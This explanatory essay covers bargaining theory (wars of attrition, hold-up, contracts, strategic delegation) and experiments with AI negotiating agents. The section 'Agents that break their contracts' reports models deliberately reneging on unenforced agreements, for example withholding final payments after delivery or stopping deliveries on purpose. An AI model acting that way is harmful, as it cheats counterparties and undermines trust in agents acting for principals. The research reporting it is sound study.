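A party's reputation is the probability that it is stubborn, which grows as long as the party holds out. If both parties demand 60% and start with a reputation of 10%, their reputations reach 27% after five hours and 100% after about eleven and a half. If neither has conceded by then, both are stubborn and will never agree, but the chance of this is only 1%.

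In equilibrium, both parties' reputations must reach 100% at the same time. If party 1's reached 100% first, a rational party 2 would know that waiting was pointless and concede immediately. Party 1 would then never concede just before that moment, which contradicts the steady rate at which it is supposed to concede. A party whose reputation would otherwise reach 100% later must therefore concede at the very start with some probability, so that its reputation rises if it doesn't concede then.

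With equal demands and interest rates, this probability is 1 minus the ratio of the weaker reputation to the stronger (restated in Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026, *Reputational Spillovers*). Suppose party 1's reputation is 10% and party 2's is 2%. Party 2 gives in immediately with probability 80%. If it does not, its reputation rises to 2%/20% = 10%, matching party 1's. Party 1 therefore expects 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, and party 2 still expects 40%.

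A smaller demand also makes a party stronger. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain in *Reputational Bargaining* that a party with a modest demand concedes at a higher rate, so its reputation grows faster if it holds out. Suppose both reputations start at 1% and interest rates are equal. If party 1 demands 55% and party 2 demands 60%, party 2 concedes at the start with probability 40%, and party 1 expects to get 46%. If party 1 had also demanded 60%, it would have expected only 40%.

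Patience helps for the same reason, whereas Maynard Smith's game oddly predicts that it hurts. Suppose an agent that pays $0.01 a minute to wait faces a person who pays $1, with a prize of $100. In the mixed equilibrium without an immediate concession, each side must concede at the rate that keeps the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. The agent therefore concedes at 1% a minute and the person at only 0.01%, so the person wins 99% of the time even though waiting costs them a hundred times as much. With stubborn types, the agent's higher concession rate helps it, because an agent that has still not conceded soon looks stubborn. If both demand 60%, each is initially thought 1% likely to be stubborn, and the person's interest rate is ten times the agent's, the person gives in at the start with probability 98%.

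As stubborn types become very rare, delay disappears. If there are also enough different demands to imitate, the parties get the shares they would have had in Rubinstein's model with frequent offers. So serious waste requires each side to see a real chance that the other is stubborn. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) ran Abreu and Gul's game in a laboratory and found that subjects imitated the stubborn types. According to Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, these subjects also made more aggressive demands and stayed in conflict longer than the theory predicts.

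### Does a fixed instruction make an AI agent stubborn?

An agent programmed to ask for 60% and reject anything less fits Abreu and Gul's definition better than most people do. But a principal's limit is often the worst price the agent may accept, like the bottom price a seller gives FishBargain. An agent that starts by asking for a better price than its limit can concede several times before it reaches the limit and refuses to concede further.

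Language models are not necessarily stubborn without such an instruction. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that agents based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, tended to make concessions and propose deals that others would accept. Their gains in that experiment were on par with those of humans, but the paper warns that an agent that concedes too readily invites exploitation.

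A principal may not be committed to its position even if its agent obeys instructions perfectly. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024), a party's ability to commit comes from what it would lose by conceding, an idea that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. A principal that can rewrite its agent's instruction with one message loses very little by conceding. The other side is then in a war of attrition with the principal, however firm the agent is. An instruction that only a board meeting can change would be more convincing.

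The instruction can matter even if the other side never sees it. In Abreu and Gul's model, the other side sees only the demand and that nobody has conceded, and it knows how common stubborn opponents are. This is enough to start a war of attrition, but not enough for a stubborn party to win it without losing much to delay. To make a rational opponent accept 40% at once, a principal would have to show that the agent's minimum is 60%, that the agent will follow it, and that nobody will change it during the talks. The agent cannot prove any of this by stating its minimum, since a flexible agent can say the same thing. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats the lack of credible commitment as a problem for language-model agents generally and tests contracts as a remedy.

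Maynard Smith argued that even truthfully announcing how long one will hold out brings no advantage, because evolution can favour opponents that ignore the announcement. This argument applies less to an agent that calculates its payoff, because such an agent does better to give in if it knows its opponent will outlast it.

Two agents that are both locked into demanding 60% can never agree, so proof of stubbornness is dangerous if both principals have it. The problem remains when nobody can tell which agents are locked. If half the agents on each side are locked, a quarter of negotiations never end in a deal. At the interest rate of 10% an hour used earlier, discounted efficiency is then about 66%, compared with 80% when only a tenth are locked.

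Principals who foresee this have a reason to ask for less. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a version by Shinsuke Kambe in which each party first chooses a demand and may then become locked into it. An excessive demand makes a party more likely to have to give in at the start, so the two choose demands that add up to 1 and agree immediately. A principal writing an agent's instructions is in a similar position, but to choose the right demand, it would need to know the other side's interest rate and how likely the other side's agent is to be locked in.

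## What is hold-up, and do AI agents do it to each other?

Delay and wars of attrition waste value during a negotiation, but hold-up can waste it beforehand. A party that expects its partner to exploit a sunk cost does not invest, so value can be lost even if the negotiation that follows is quick and polite.

### How a sunk cost weakens a bargainer

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagine a printer who installs a press to serve one publisher for $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and the equivalent of $4,000 a day to buy, so the printer just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can find an excuse to cut its payment to just above $3,500, and the printer's best option is to accept. The $2,000 difference is the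 "appropriable" part of the press's earnings, which the first publisher can take without losing the press. Without a second publisher, the appropriable part would be $3,000, because moving the press elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day.

Before buying the press, the printer could choose among many customers, but afterward it depends on one. Oliver Williamson, whose 1985 book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* made the problem central to the study of firms, called this change the "fundamental transformation". The newspaper can also depend on the printer. If it can't print tomorrow's edition anywhere else, the printer can demand more money by claiming that the press has broken down. Klein and colleagues suggest this is why newspapers generally own their presses. Book publishers, who are in less of a hurry and can use a printer anywhere in the country, generally don't.

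A contract that sets the price at $5,500 doesn't remove the threat. A printer who illegally withdraws the press can do a newspaper a lot of damage before any court rules, so the prospect of delay can force a concession. Firms protect themselves by keeping standby equipment, holding larger stocks and buying machines that are less closely fitted to one customer. These precautions use up real resources, whereas a cut in the rent only moves money from one side to the other.

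### The supplier's decision, worked backwards

The experiment by Yao and colleagues from the first section uses a simple version of the problem. A supplier can spend $8,000 adapting a unit to one buyer's equipment. This raises the unit's value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, a net gain of $4,000 after the supplier's cost. The unit is worth nothing to anyone else. The buyer can see whether the supplier has adapted it, but no court can verify this, so a contract cannot pay for the adaptation directly. After the supplier decides, the buyer makes one final offer.

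Backward induction solves such a game from the last move to the first. At the end, the supplier accepts any positive offer, because any $8,000 it spent on adapting is gone either way. The buyer knows this and offers, say, $1,000 whether or not the supplier has adapted. The supplier therefore expects to lose $7,000 if it adapts and to make $1,000 if it doesn't, so it doesn't adapt. The sale still goes ahead, but it creates $10,000 of surplus instead of the possible $14,000, an undiscounted efficiency of 71%.

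The buyer does not need this much power for the investment to fail. Suppose the supplier can expect to get a share s of the unit's value. Adapting raises that value by $12,000 and costs $8,000, so the supplier adapts only if

s × 12,000 > 8,000, or s > 2/3

With an even split, the supplier makes $5,000 without adapting and $11,000 − $8,000 = $3,000 if it adapts. In Rubinstein's model, a supplier that makes the first offer gets 53% when both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, but that is still too little to make adapting worthwhile. If the buyer is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, the supplier gets 71% and adapts. So patience can affect whether the supplier adapts as well as how the money is split.

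### Contracts, and how renegotiation undoes them

Suppose a contract committed the two to a sale at $15,000 whether or not the supplier adapted. The supplier would save $8,000 by not adapting, so the buyer would expect to pay $15,000 for a unit worth $10,000 and would refuse to sign. A fixed price works much better when the investment lowers the supplier's own costs, because the supplier keeps everything it saves. Economists call such investments "selfish" and those that benefit the partner, like the adaptation here, "cooperative".

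An option contract does better by giving the buyer the right, but not the duty, to buy at $15,000. The buyer uses this right only if the unit is worth more than $15,000 to it, which is true only after adaptation. The supplier must therefore adapt to make a sale, and it earns $15,000 − $8,000 = $7,000. The contract has no term about the adaptation, so a court doesn't need to verify it. Any option price between $10,000 and $22,000 gives the supplier the same incentive to adapt.

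This protection disappears if the buyer can let the option lapse and then make its own offer. A supplier with an adapted unit and no other customer would accept $1,000. The supplier foresees this, so it doesn't adapt. *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (Hausch and Che, 1999) generalises this result. *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs* (Vercammen) summarises it as showing that contracts have no value if the investment is purely cooperative and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. Vercammen also shows that contracts can regain their value under different assumptions about what the two sides know.

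Renegotiation is hard to rule out because both sides want it once the option has lapsed. An unsold unit is worth $22,000 to the buyer and nothing to the supplier, so both prefer any price in between to no sale. Oliver Hart and John Moore had already shown in 1988 that contracts setting only prices leave investment inefficient when the parties can renegotiate.

The buyer may not want a firm option at $15,000. It would get $7,000 from the option but close to $10,000 without a contract, because it could then buy the unadapted unit for almost nothing. An option price between $10,000 and $12,000 would leave both sides better off than having no contract.

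Courts can also protect an investment by making a buyer who breaks a contract pay damages, but the usual measure, expectation damages, works badly here. It gives the supplier the profit it would have made if the buyer had kept to the contract. The supplier would have made the same $15,000 on an unadapted unit, so it still saves money by not adapting. Che and Chung (1999), in *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments*, find that expectation damages induce no cooperative investment. Reliance damages, which repay what the supplier spent in expectation of a sale, achieve the efficient result if the parties can renegotiate, but a court can award them only if it can establish what the supplier spent.

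### Ownership, outside options and the right to make the offer

If the buyer owned the supplier's workshop, it could order the adaptation, pay the $8,000 and keep the whole $22,000. Klein and colleagues argued that as equipment becomes more specialised, the costs of writing and enforcing contracts generally rise faster than the costs of common ownership, so firms in this position tend to merge. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, objected that this does not explain why a self-interested supplier would behave any better as an employee.

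In their own theory, ownership matters because contracts have gaps. The owner of an asset has the residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If a publisher unexpectedly wants a second print run and the contract doesn't cover one, whoever owns the press can refuse. The owner therefore gets more of the gain when the two renegotiate, and has more reason to invest beforehand. But the side without control has less reason to invest, so buying the workshop could make things worse if the adaptation depends on the supplier's effort and ingenuity.

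A supplier with another customer, like the printer with a second publisher, is harder to exploit. But looking for another customer can itself be wasteful. Morita and Servátka (2018) describe searching for alternative partners as a form of opportunism, because it can improve a party's bargaining position without adding value to the trade.

The buyer's outside option can also help the supplier. Suppose the two normally split the value evenly, but the buyer could gain $12,000 elsewhere and so will not accept less. An unadapted unit, worth $10,000, then does not sell. If the supplier adapts the unit, the buyer gets its $12,000 and the supplier keeps $10,000, or $2,000 after its costs. The buyer gains $12,000 whether or not the supplier adapts, so the supplier keeps all the value above that. In a 2004 laboratory study by Randolph Sloof and colleagues, which Yao and colleagues summarise, investment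 still fell short of the efficient level when the buyer had such an option. When the option was too small to affect the price in theory, hold-up was milder than predicted.

The simplest remedy is to let the supplier make the final offer. It can then ask $21,000 for an adapted unit and $9,000 for an unadapted one, so adapting earns it an extra $4,000. But if the buyer also has to invest before the price is set, the supplier can now hold up the buyer.

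### The experiment with AI agents

Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) tested several of these contracts in a laboratory experiment with 960 people, reported in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* Yao and colleagues ran four of that experiment's treatments with AI agents and added a fifth. The main games paired Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in both roles, and Sol with itself. The researchers told each agent which firm it represented, gave it the full rules and instructed it to maximise that firm's profit.

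The study used 96 scenarios, covering three sites in each of 32 lines of business. In one, a vendor can adapt a seawater treatment unit to fittings embedded in an aquarium's tank walls. Half the scenarios tripled all the amounts, and half used a different wording. Each of the three pairings played every scenario once under each contract, for 1,440 games in total. In each game, both agents first decided whether to take part or sign. If either declined, both earned nothing. Otherwise, the seller then decided whether to adapt.

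The table shows how often both sides took part and the seller adapted.

| Contract | What happens after the seller's decision | Investment in theory | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Buyer makes a final offer | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The same, but the rules mention $15,000 as a common, non-binding price | No | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | Sale at $15,000 | No | 23.4% | 0% |
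| Firm option | Buyer may buy at $15,000, otherwise no sale | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | Buyer may buy at $15,000 or make a final offer | No | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents did what backward induction predicts. Every game played without a contract, with the reference price or with the renegotiable option ended in the sale of an unadapted unit, nearly always for the lowest or second-lowest price the rules allowed. The agents therefore realised 71% of the possible surplus under these three arrangements, compared with 100% under the firm option. The fixed price produced no surplus because every buyer refused to sign, whereas 46 of 64 human pairs signed.

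People and agents differed most under the renegotiable option. In theory it is no better than having no contract, but it raised investment among people by 26 percentage points. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract acts as a reference point. A seller who has signed a contract naming $15,000 may feel entitled to a similar amount and turn down an insulting offer, and a buyer who expects this offers more. According to Hoppe and Schmitz, concern for the other side's payoff does not explain the increase, because the buyer is equally free to set the price with or without the contract. Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, also found in an experiment that an initial contract affects how people renegotiate.

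The human and AI figures come from separate studies with different incentives and interfaces, so the 67-point gap does not precisely measure how agents and people differ. Within each study, though, making the option renegotiable lowered investment, by about 24 points among people and by 100 among agents.

### Would a buyer really offer so little?

No seller adapted without the firm option, so the main games never showed how a buyer treats an adapted unit. Yao and colleagues tested this by telling new buyer agents that the seller had adapted. None offered more than $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000 to the buyer, and none used the renegotiable option.

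Buyers that had already played the opening stage of a game were occasionally more generous. Opus buyers offered at least the cost of adapting in 11 of 64 cases with no contract and in 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option. Sol buyers never did. Adapting cost $8,000 but raised the average offer by at most $1,430 for each model and contract, so a seller who expected to be held up was right.

The researchers also told 768 seller agents that they had adapted and that the buyer was offering either $1,000 or half the cost of the adaptation. All of them accepted, with no sign of the resentment that might protect a human seller. One Opus seller wrote that "this is a one-time interaction, so rejecting buys no future leverage".

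In a variant that did not ask the agents for written reasons, the contract may have acted as a weak reference point. Opus sellers rejected offers of zero in 21 of 65 cases under the renegotiable option, compared with only 2 of 96 without a contract. But a seller loses nothing by refusing zero, and no seller in this variant adapted unless the option was firm.

### Calculation or a rule of thumb?

To rule out that agents simply adapt whenever they see a firm option, the researchers changed the option price so that adapting became a mistake.

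In some games the price was below the value of the unadapted unit, so the buyer would buy either way and adapting only added a cost. In others the price was too low to repay the adaptation. One unit cost $30,000 to adapt and had an option price of $21,000, and a Sol seller correctly worked out that adapting would lose $9,000. In the remaining games the price was above the adapted value, so the buyer would never buy. Only one of the 185 sellers adapted, an Opus agent that expected to renegotiate although the contract ruled this out.

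Letting the seller name the final price reverses the predictions, which provided another check. With no contract, all 192 sellers adapted the unit and charged $21,000 to $22,000. With the renegotiable option, none of 192 did. The option was meant to protect the investment, but it discouraged it because a buyer facing a high price for an adapted unit would use the option and pay only $15,000, leaving the seller $7,000 after its costs. The seller could get $9,000 to $10,000 for an unadapted unit, which the buyer would not want at $15,000. The sellers cannot have been following a rule such as "never invest without a firm contract", since they all invested when there was no contract.

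The instructions could still have caused the result, so the team varied them. They removed the order to maximise profit, replaced the payoff formulas with plain business language, left out the statement that the deal was a one-off, dropped the request for reasons and had agents act through software tools. They also added a third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every seller in these variants adapted under the firm option. Across the main games and the variants, 5,194 sellers faced the decision without the firm option, and two adapted. One, a DeepSeek seller, expected the buyer to pay the full $22,000. The buyer offered $1,000, the seller accepted, and the seller's principal lost $7,000.

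### How far the result reaches

These checks make it unlikely that one phrase in the prompt explains the behaviour. But even without the profit instruction, each agent was acting as a firm's sales or procurement agent. An assistant with broader goals, or one whose user wants to be fair to a local supplier, might offer more. The main results also rest on two models.

A single final offer from the buyer makes hold-up as severe as it can be. If the two sides instead haggled and split the value evenly, a supplier would adapt without a contract only if the cost was below $6,000, so it still would not adapt at the $8,000 used here. The renegotiable option wouldn't help either, since the buyer would get $11,000 by haggling and only $7,000 by using the option. Haggling would also add the risk of delay, because Liang and Xu found that agents take longer to agree than theory predicts.

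The agents also could not talk freely. Experiments by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, which Yao and colleagues cite, found that promises and threats reduce hold-up between people, and that a sense of fairness makes promises more believable than threats. A buyer's agent that could promise $12,000 for an adapted unit might persuade the seller to go ahead. That would help only if the buyer kept its promise, and nothing in the experiment would have forced it to.

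The success of the firm option also depends on the game's rules, which made renegotiation impossible. Two real companies can usually renegotiate a deal when it suits them both. A seller could instead instruct its agent to refuse less than $15,000 for an adapted unit, but it would have to convince the buyer that it would not change the instruction later. Yao and colleagues did not test whether principals can bind their agents this way.

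### Agents that break their contracts

In these games the rules enforced every contract. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents do when nothing enforces an agreement. In its main setting, a customer and a caterer write a contract in ordinary language and carry it out over eleven weeks, alternating between payment and delivery. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles.

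The researchers tested how models keep contracts separately from how they negotiate them. They gave each model 180 ready-made contracts and a programmed partner that kept its side as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The 90% figure was for GPT-5.6 Sol playing the customer, which typically withheld the last payment after the caterer had delivered everything. It gained an average of about $166 from the deal, compared with $144 for a program that honoured the contract.

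This is simple non-payment rather than hold-up in the strict sense, because the agents could not renegotiate. But like the supplier with an adapted unit, the caterer is exposed because it has already spent its money. Suppliers broke contracts too. One Opus supplier delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then stopped on purpose. Changing the payment schedule would only change who is exposed, because a customer that pays everything in advance has to trust the caterer to deliver.

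The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty does not seem to be the main cause of the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate, so some of the suppliers' breaches may have been errors.

The rates fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when the researchers forbade the agents to break the contract first or told them that they would deal with the partner again. But with both instructions, suppliers earned substantially less than the program that honoured its contracts, so a principal who cares only about profit from one deal has little reason to give these instructions.

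*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tested an alternative, automatic enforcement, in a board game in which two agents need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. An agent could promise to pay for its partner's later moves and then break the promise. Averaged over six mostly older models, agents failed to make 32% of these payments when due. This is close to hold-up, because one player may have to help now and rely on the other to help later.

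When the agents could first negotiate a contract that a program would carry out, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The weaker player, who could not finish without help, scored 68% higher than without a contract. The stronger player's score did not rise significantly.

The form of the contract also mattered. On boards where both players needed help, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the program, and 46% when the agreement stayed in ordinary language and another model judged what it covered. The two kinds of contract covered about as many moves, so the terms themselves were not worse. But agents with a contract in ordinary language made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often reasoning that the contract was enough.

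A program can enforce a term only if it can check whether the term has been met. This is easy for a move on a board, but no court could check the supplier's adaptation, and neither could a program unless it had better information. A program could carry out a firm option, because it need only record whether the buyer had bought, but it would not stop the two firms from making a new deal afterwards.

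### A third party that can block the agent

Like the buyer and seller, the marketplace where they trade can exploit a sunk investment. An agent that trades through someone's account needs the marketplace's permission, or at least its tolerance. If a user has spent weeks setting up the agent and its developer has adapted it to the marketplace, the marketplace can threaten to block the agent unless it receives a share of the gains.

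Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model this with three parties: the user, the agent's developer and the platform. They divide the surplus by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join. The user's and the developer's payoffs each include one-sixth of the value the two could create together without the platform's consent. That value is zero if the platform can block the agent at will. If a right to delegate raises it to $60, the user and the developer each get $10 more. Their own investment makes the right more valuable, so both have more reason to invest.

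Zhang and Xu propose protecting agents that pass a certified safety standard and letting platforms refuse the rest. If platforms had to admit every agent, developers would spend too little on safety, because a developer bears only part of the damage when its agent leaks other people's data or overloads the site. The proposal follows Grossman and Hart's logic, since certification changes who has the residual right to refuse. The argument is theoretical, and its simulations use assumed values.

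### What repeated dealing could change

A buyer that holds up a supplier may later lose the supplier's cooperation. Klein and colleagues thought businesses rely heavily on this threat of lost trade because it is expensive to write a clause for every possibility or to go to court. Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2017) also mention reputation and relational contracts as explanations for cooperation where property rights are poorly defined. Relational contracts are informal agreements that the parties keep for the sake of future business.

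Suppose the supplier and buyer in the $8,000 example meet again and again, with an informal understanding that the buyer pays a price p, in thousands of dollars, for each adapted unit. If the buyer ever pays less, the supplier never adapts again. A buyer that keeps to the understanding gains 22 − p each time. One that breaks it gains about 22 once and then 10 each time, from unadapted units that cost it almost nothing. With a discount factor δ from one deal to the next, it keeps to the understanding if

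22 − p ≥ (1 − δ) × 22 + δ × 10, or p ≤ 12δ

The supplier needs at least $8,000, so δ must be at least 2/3. At δ = 0.9, the buyer would pay up to $10,800. However patient it was, it would not pay $15,000 unless the supplier threatened to stop selling to it altogether. Carrying out that threat would cost the supplier almost nothing, because it earns almost nothing on unadapted units. If the buyer refused to pay, it would lose the whole $22,000 in every later deal, so it would pay $15,000 if δ were at least 15/22, or about 0.68.

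The relevant δ depends on how soon and how likely the next deal is, not on how fast the agents exchange messages. A firm that orders every month has more to lose than one that buys a machine every ten years. An agent that considers only the current order's profit would ignore this future loss, however often its principal ordered.

None of these experiments had the same partners play the hold-up game repeatedly. Yao and colleagues removed the sentence saying that the deal was a one-off, which made no difference, but they did not offer the agents any later deals to protect. In the catering experiment, telling agents about future dealings was one of the two changes that reduced breaches most. The agents were only told about these dealings, so the result shows how they respond to the instruction rather than how they would behave over a real series of orders.

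Formal contracts may also be more useful when firms deal repeatedly. *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Holdup Problem* analyses a seller that makes a new investment for the same buyer in every period. A fixed-price contract that would be useless in a single sale can sometimes support more investment when the parties combine it with an informal understanding. In other cases the parties do better without a formal contract, partly because a contract affects the price they would renegotiate if the understanding broke down.

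## What changes when the bargainer is an agent with its own instructions?

People who haggle for themselves can always accept less than they said they would, and the other side knows it. A representative may lack that freedom, which can help the person who sent it. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) started a line of work on how a bargainer can gain by giving up the power to concede. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a player who sends an agent with irreversible instructions.

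If the buyer in the $60/$100 sale makes a single final offer, a seller who bargains in person will accept $61, so the buyer offers $61. But if the seller sends an agent that cannot accept less than $90, and the buyer knows that nobody can change this before the offer lapses, the buyer will offer $90 rather than lose the deal. The seller's gain rises from $1 to $30, although its outside option is no better than before. If the seller had misjudged the buyer's value and set the minimum at $101, there would have been no sale.

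Economists call this strategic delegation. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) models rival firms whose owners write their managers' pay contracts. When the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner pays the manager more for extra output than that output adds to profit.

Suppose two firms make the same product for $10 a unit, and the market price is $40 minus the total number of units. If both managers maximise profit, each makes 10 units and each firm earns $100. Suppose one owner then rewards output so generously that the manager acts as if a unit cost only $4. That manager makes 14 units, and the rival, who knows about the contract, cuts back to 8. The first firm earns $112 and the rival $64. If the rival's owner copies the contract, each firm makes 12 units and earns $72. The owners face a prisoner's dilemma, because each earns more with the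 distorted contract whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither uses it than if both do.

The distortion can also go the other way when firms sell differentiated goods and compete on price. Owners then pay managers less than the marginal profit on extra output, which keeps prices higher and helps both firms. Fershtman and Judd conclude that, in general, principals distort their agents' incentives when those agents compete with other principals' agents.

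### Instructions that are secret or easy to change

The buyer in the first example offered $90 because it knew about the instruction, but a language-model agent's instructions usually sit in a prompt that the other side cannot see. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows that a hidden contract cannot commit anyone if two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of getting an agent to do its job, and the principal and the agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Hidden contracts then add no new outcomes in Nash equilibrium, the basic kind of equilibrium, which does not rule out empty threats.

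In the $60/$100 sale, the buyer cannot react to an instruction it does not see. If it is going to offer $61, a $90 minimum only loses the sale, so the seller has no reason to set one. In another equilibrium, the buyer expects a $90 minimum and offers $90. This was already a Nash equilibrium without an agent, supported by the seller's threat to refuse anything less, but a seller bargaining in person would not carry out that threat. An agent locked into a $90 minimum would carry it out, so a hidden instruction can back up a belief the buyer already holds, although it cannot create that belief.

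Katz also argues that his two conditions typically fail, so terms that a principal wrote only to motivate its agent or share risk can also commit the agent. Similarly, a minimum price could commit an AI agent even if the firm set it only because weaker models sometimes accept deals that lose money. The other side can guess that a minimum exists without seeing it, because it knows why a firm would want one. However, a minimum that serves both to prevent bad deals and to commit the agent may do neither perfectly. In *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, Cai and Cont (2004) study a seller who pays an intermediary a commission above a minimum price, and find that incentives and commitment are substitutes.

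Instructions are a weaker commitment if the principal can revise them. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, by Bester and Sákovics, models an intermediary who bargains for a seller and can interrupt the talks to renegotiate its contract. In the model, some commitment survives because renegotiation takes time, and delegation always brings gains if the players are patient enough.

Those gains could be tiny for a principal that answers quickly. Suppose everyone expects the $60/$100 sale to go through at $75 after such an interruption. If the interruption costs the buyer 10% of its $25 gain, the buyer will pay up to $77.50 to avoid it. If the principal replies within a minute and the interruption costs only 0.1%, the buyer will pay at most 2.5 cents extra. A firm that wants its agent's limits to improve its price therefore has a reason to keep its approval process slow.

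### Patience as an instruction

A principal can also choose how patient its agent is. Liang and Xu distinguish economic patience, the discount factor that reflects what the principal actually loses by waiting, from strategic patience, the one the principal tells the agent to act on. Rubinstein's model needs only one δ, because the person who decides whether to wait also bears the loss. With AI agents the two discount factors can differ, because the agents can exchange offers in seconds, while the principal's actual loss from each round depends on things like human review and approval.

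Economists had already considered patience as a commitment device. *Equity-Based Compensation and Intertemporal Incentives in Dynamic Oligopoly Games* (Petkov, 2004) shows that patience can give a firm a competitive advantage when its rival cuts its output as the firm raises its own.

In bargaining, the advantage can be very large. Rubinstein's formula gives the first proposer a share of

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

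Let δ1 be the first proposer's discount factor and δ2 the responder's. With both at 0.9, the first proposer's share was about 0.53. If the first proposer's principal raises δ1 to 0.99, the share rises to 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92. In the $60/$100 sale, a seller's agent that proposes first could then ask for $96.70 instead of $81.05. The buyer accepts a gain of only $3.30 because it loses 10% by waiting a round, and the seller's agent would reject any counteroffer much better for the buyer.

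The seller's actual loss from waiting has not changed. The instruction works only if the buyer's side knows about it and believes the agent will follow it. If the buyer's principal also chooses 0.99, the first proposer's share falls back to 0.01/0.0199, or about 0.50.

### Is this a prisoner's dilemma?

In Rubinstein's game the agents still agree at once, so two principals who both choose a δ of 0.99 jointly lose nothing. But if something else causes a delay, such as private information or a possibly stubborn opponent, these agents will wait longer. An agent with a δ of 0.99 would turn down $20 now for anything above $22.12 ten rounds later. If its principal really loses 10% a round, that $22.12 is worth only $7.71 to the principal now.

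The table compares Rubinstein's game with Abreu and Gul's contest, in which both sides demand 60% and each is initially thought 1% likely to be stubborn. It shows roughly what share of the surplus each principal expects after a real loss of 10% a round. The figures for Rubinstein's game average over who proposes first.

| Discount factors the principals choose | Rubinstein's game | Contest with possible stubborn types |
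|---|---|---|
| Both 0.9 | 50% each | 40% each |
| One 0.99, the other 0.9 | 91% and 9% | 60% and 40% |
| Both 0.99 | 50% each | 14% each |

In Rubinstein's game, a principal does better by giving its agent a δ of 0.99 whatever the other principal does, but this causes no joint loss, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. In the contest, two agents with a δ of 0.99 take about 25 rounds on average instead of two or three, and the wait destroys about 72% of the surplus. A principal facing such an agent does better to leave its own at 0.9 and give in early. The contest is therefore a game of chicken, in which each principal wants to have the tougher agent but both do badly if both agents are tough.

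A principal usually has to write its agent's instructions before it knows how the talks will go. With these numbers, if the chance of a contest is above zero but below about 60%, the principals face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by choosing 0.99 whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had stayed at 0.9. If the chance is higher than that, they face a game of chicken.

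In other models too, instructions that suit each principal separately can work badly together. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat agent design as a strategic game whose equilibria can harm everyone, and argue for mediation. Dutta finds immediate agreement between familiar bargainers, but also equilibria with delay. However, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites a 1991 result by Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai that delegation can support a wide range of outcomes even in a game played once, so delegation need not lead to a race to be toughest.

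Even principals who choose identical rules may fail to trade. In Xie (2026), *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, a seller promises to leave the buyer a certain share of the good's value, and the buyer demands a minimum share, but each agent applies its rule to its own estimate of the value. If both shares are 40%, and the seller's agent estimates the value at $110 while the buyer's agent estimates it at $100, the seller asks for $66 and the buyer will pay at most $60. Xie's model predicts that principals will write rigid instructions when they cannot check how the other side's agent works, and allow more discretion when they can.

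### Changing the patience in the prompt

Liang and Xu tested strategic patience with 2,700 negotiations, 540 of them new and the rest from their main experiment. They gave one side's agent a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other side's at 0.9. Both agents knew both numbers. Liang and Xu then calculated what each principal would have earned if its real discount factor were 0.9 or 0.7.

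The table shows which setting gave each of the nine models its highest average payoff.

| Principal's real δ | Side | Matching it was best | Understating it was best | Overstating it was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 4 models | 5 models | Not tested |
| 0.9 | Seller | 9 models | None | Not tested |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 4 models | 2 models | 3 models |
| 0.7 | Seller | 2 models | None | 7 models |

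The sellers' results fit the theory fairly well, since most sellers with a real δ of 0.7 gained by appearing more patient. The buyers' results are harder to explain. With a real δ of 0.9, GPT-5-mini earned 234 more when prompted with 0.7, and GPT-4o-mini earned 278 more, which are big differences when the available surplus averages about 1,560. Depending on the model, understating patience helped by making agreement more likely, improving the terms or shortening the talks. When the seller made the first offer, buyers on average did best at 0.7.

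Choosing the best setting separately for each model and situation would have gained buyers an average of 75 and sellers an average of 18 when the real δ was 0.9. These averages probably overstate the gains, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, with only 15 negotiations per setting in each situation. Their statistical tests do show that the settings affected payoffs.

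More patient agents also negotiated for longer. They averaged 3.39 rounds when both agents had a δ of 0.9, compared with 2.63 when the buyer's δ was 0.4 and 2.82 when the seller's δ was 0.4. When the researchers removed discounting from the prompts, the average rose to 4.02 rounds, with no detectable change in undiscounted efficiency.

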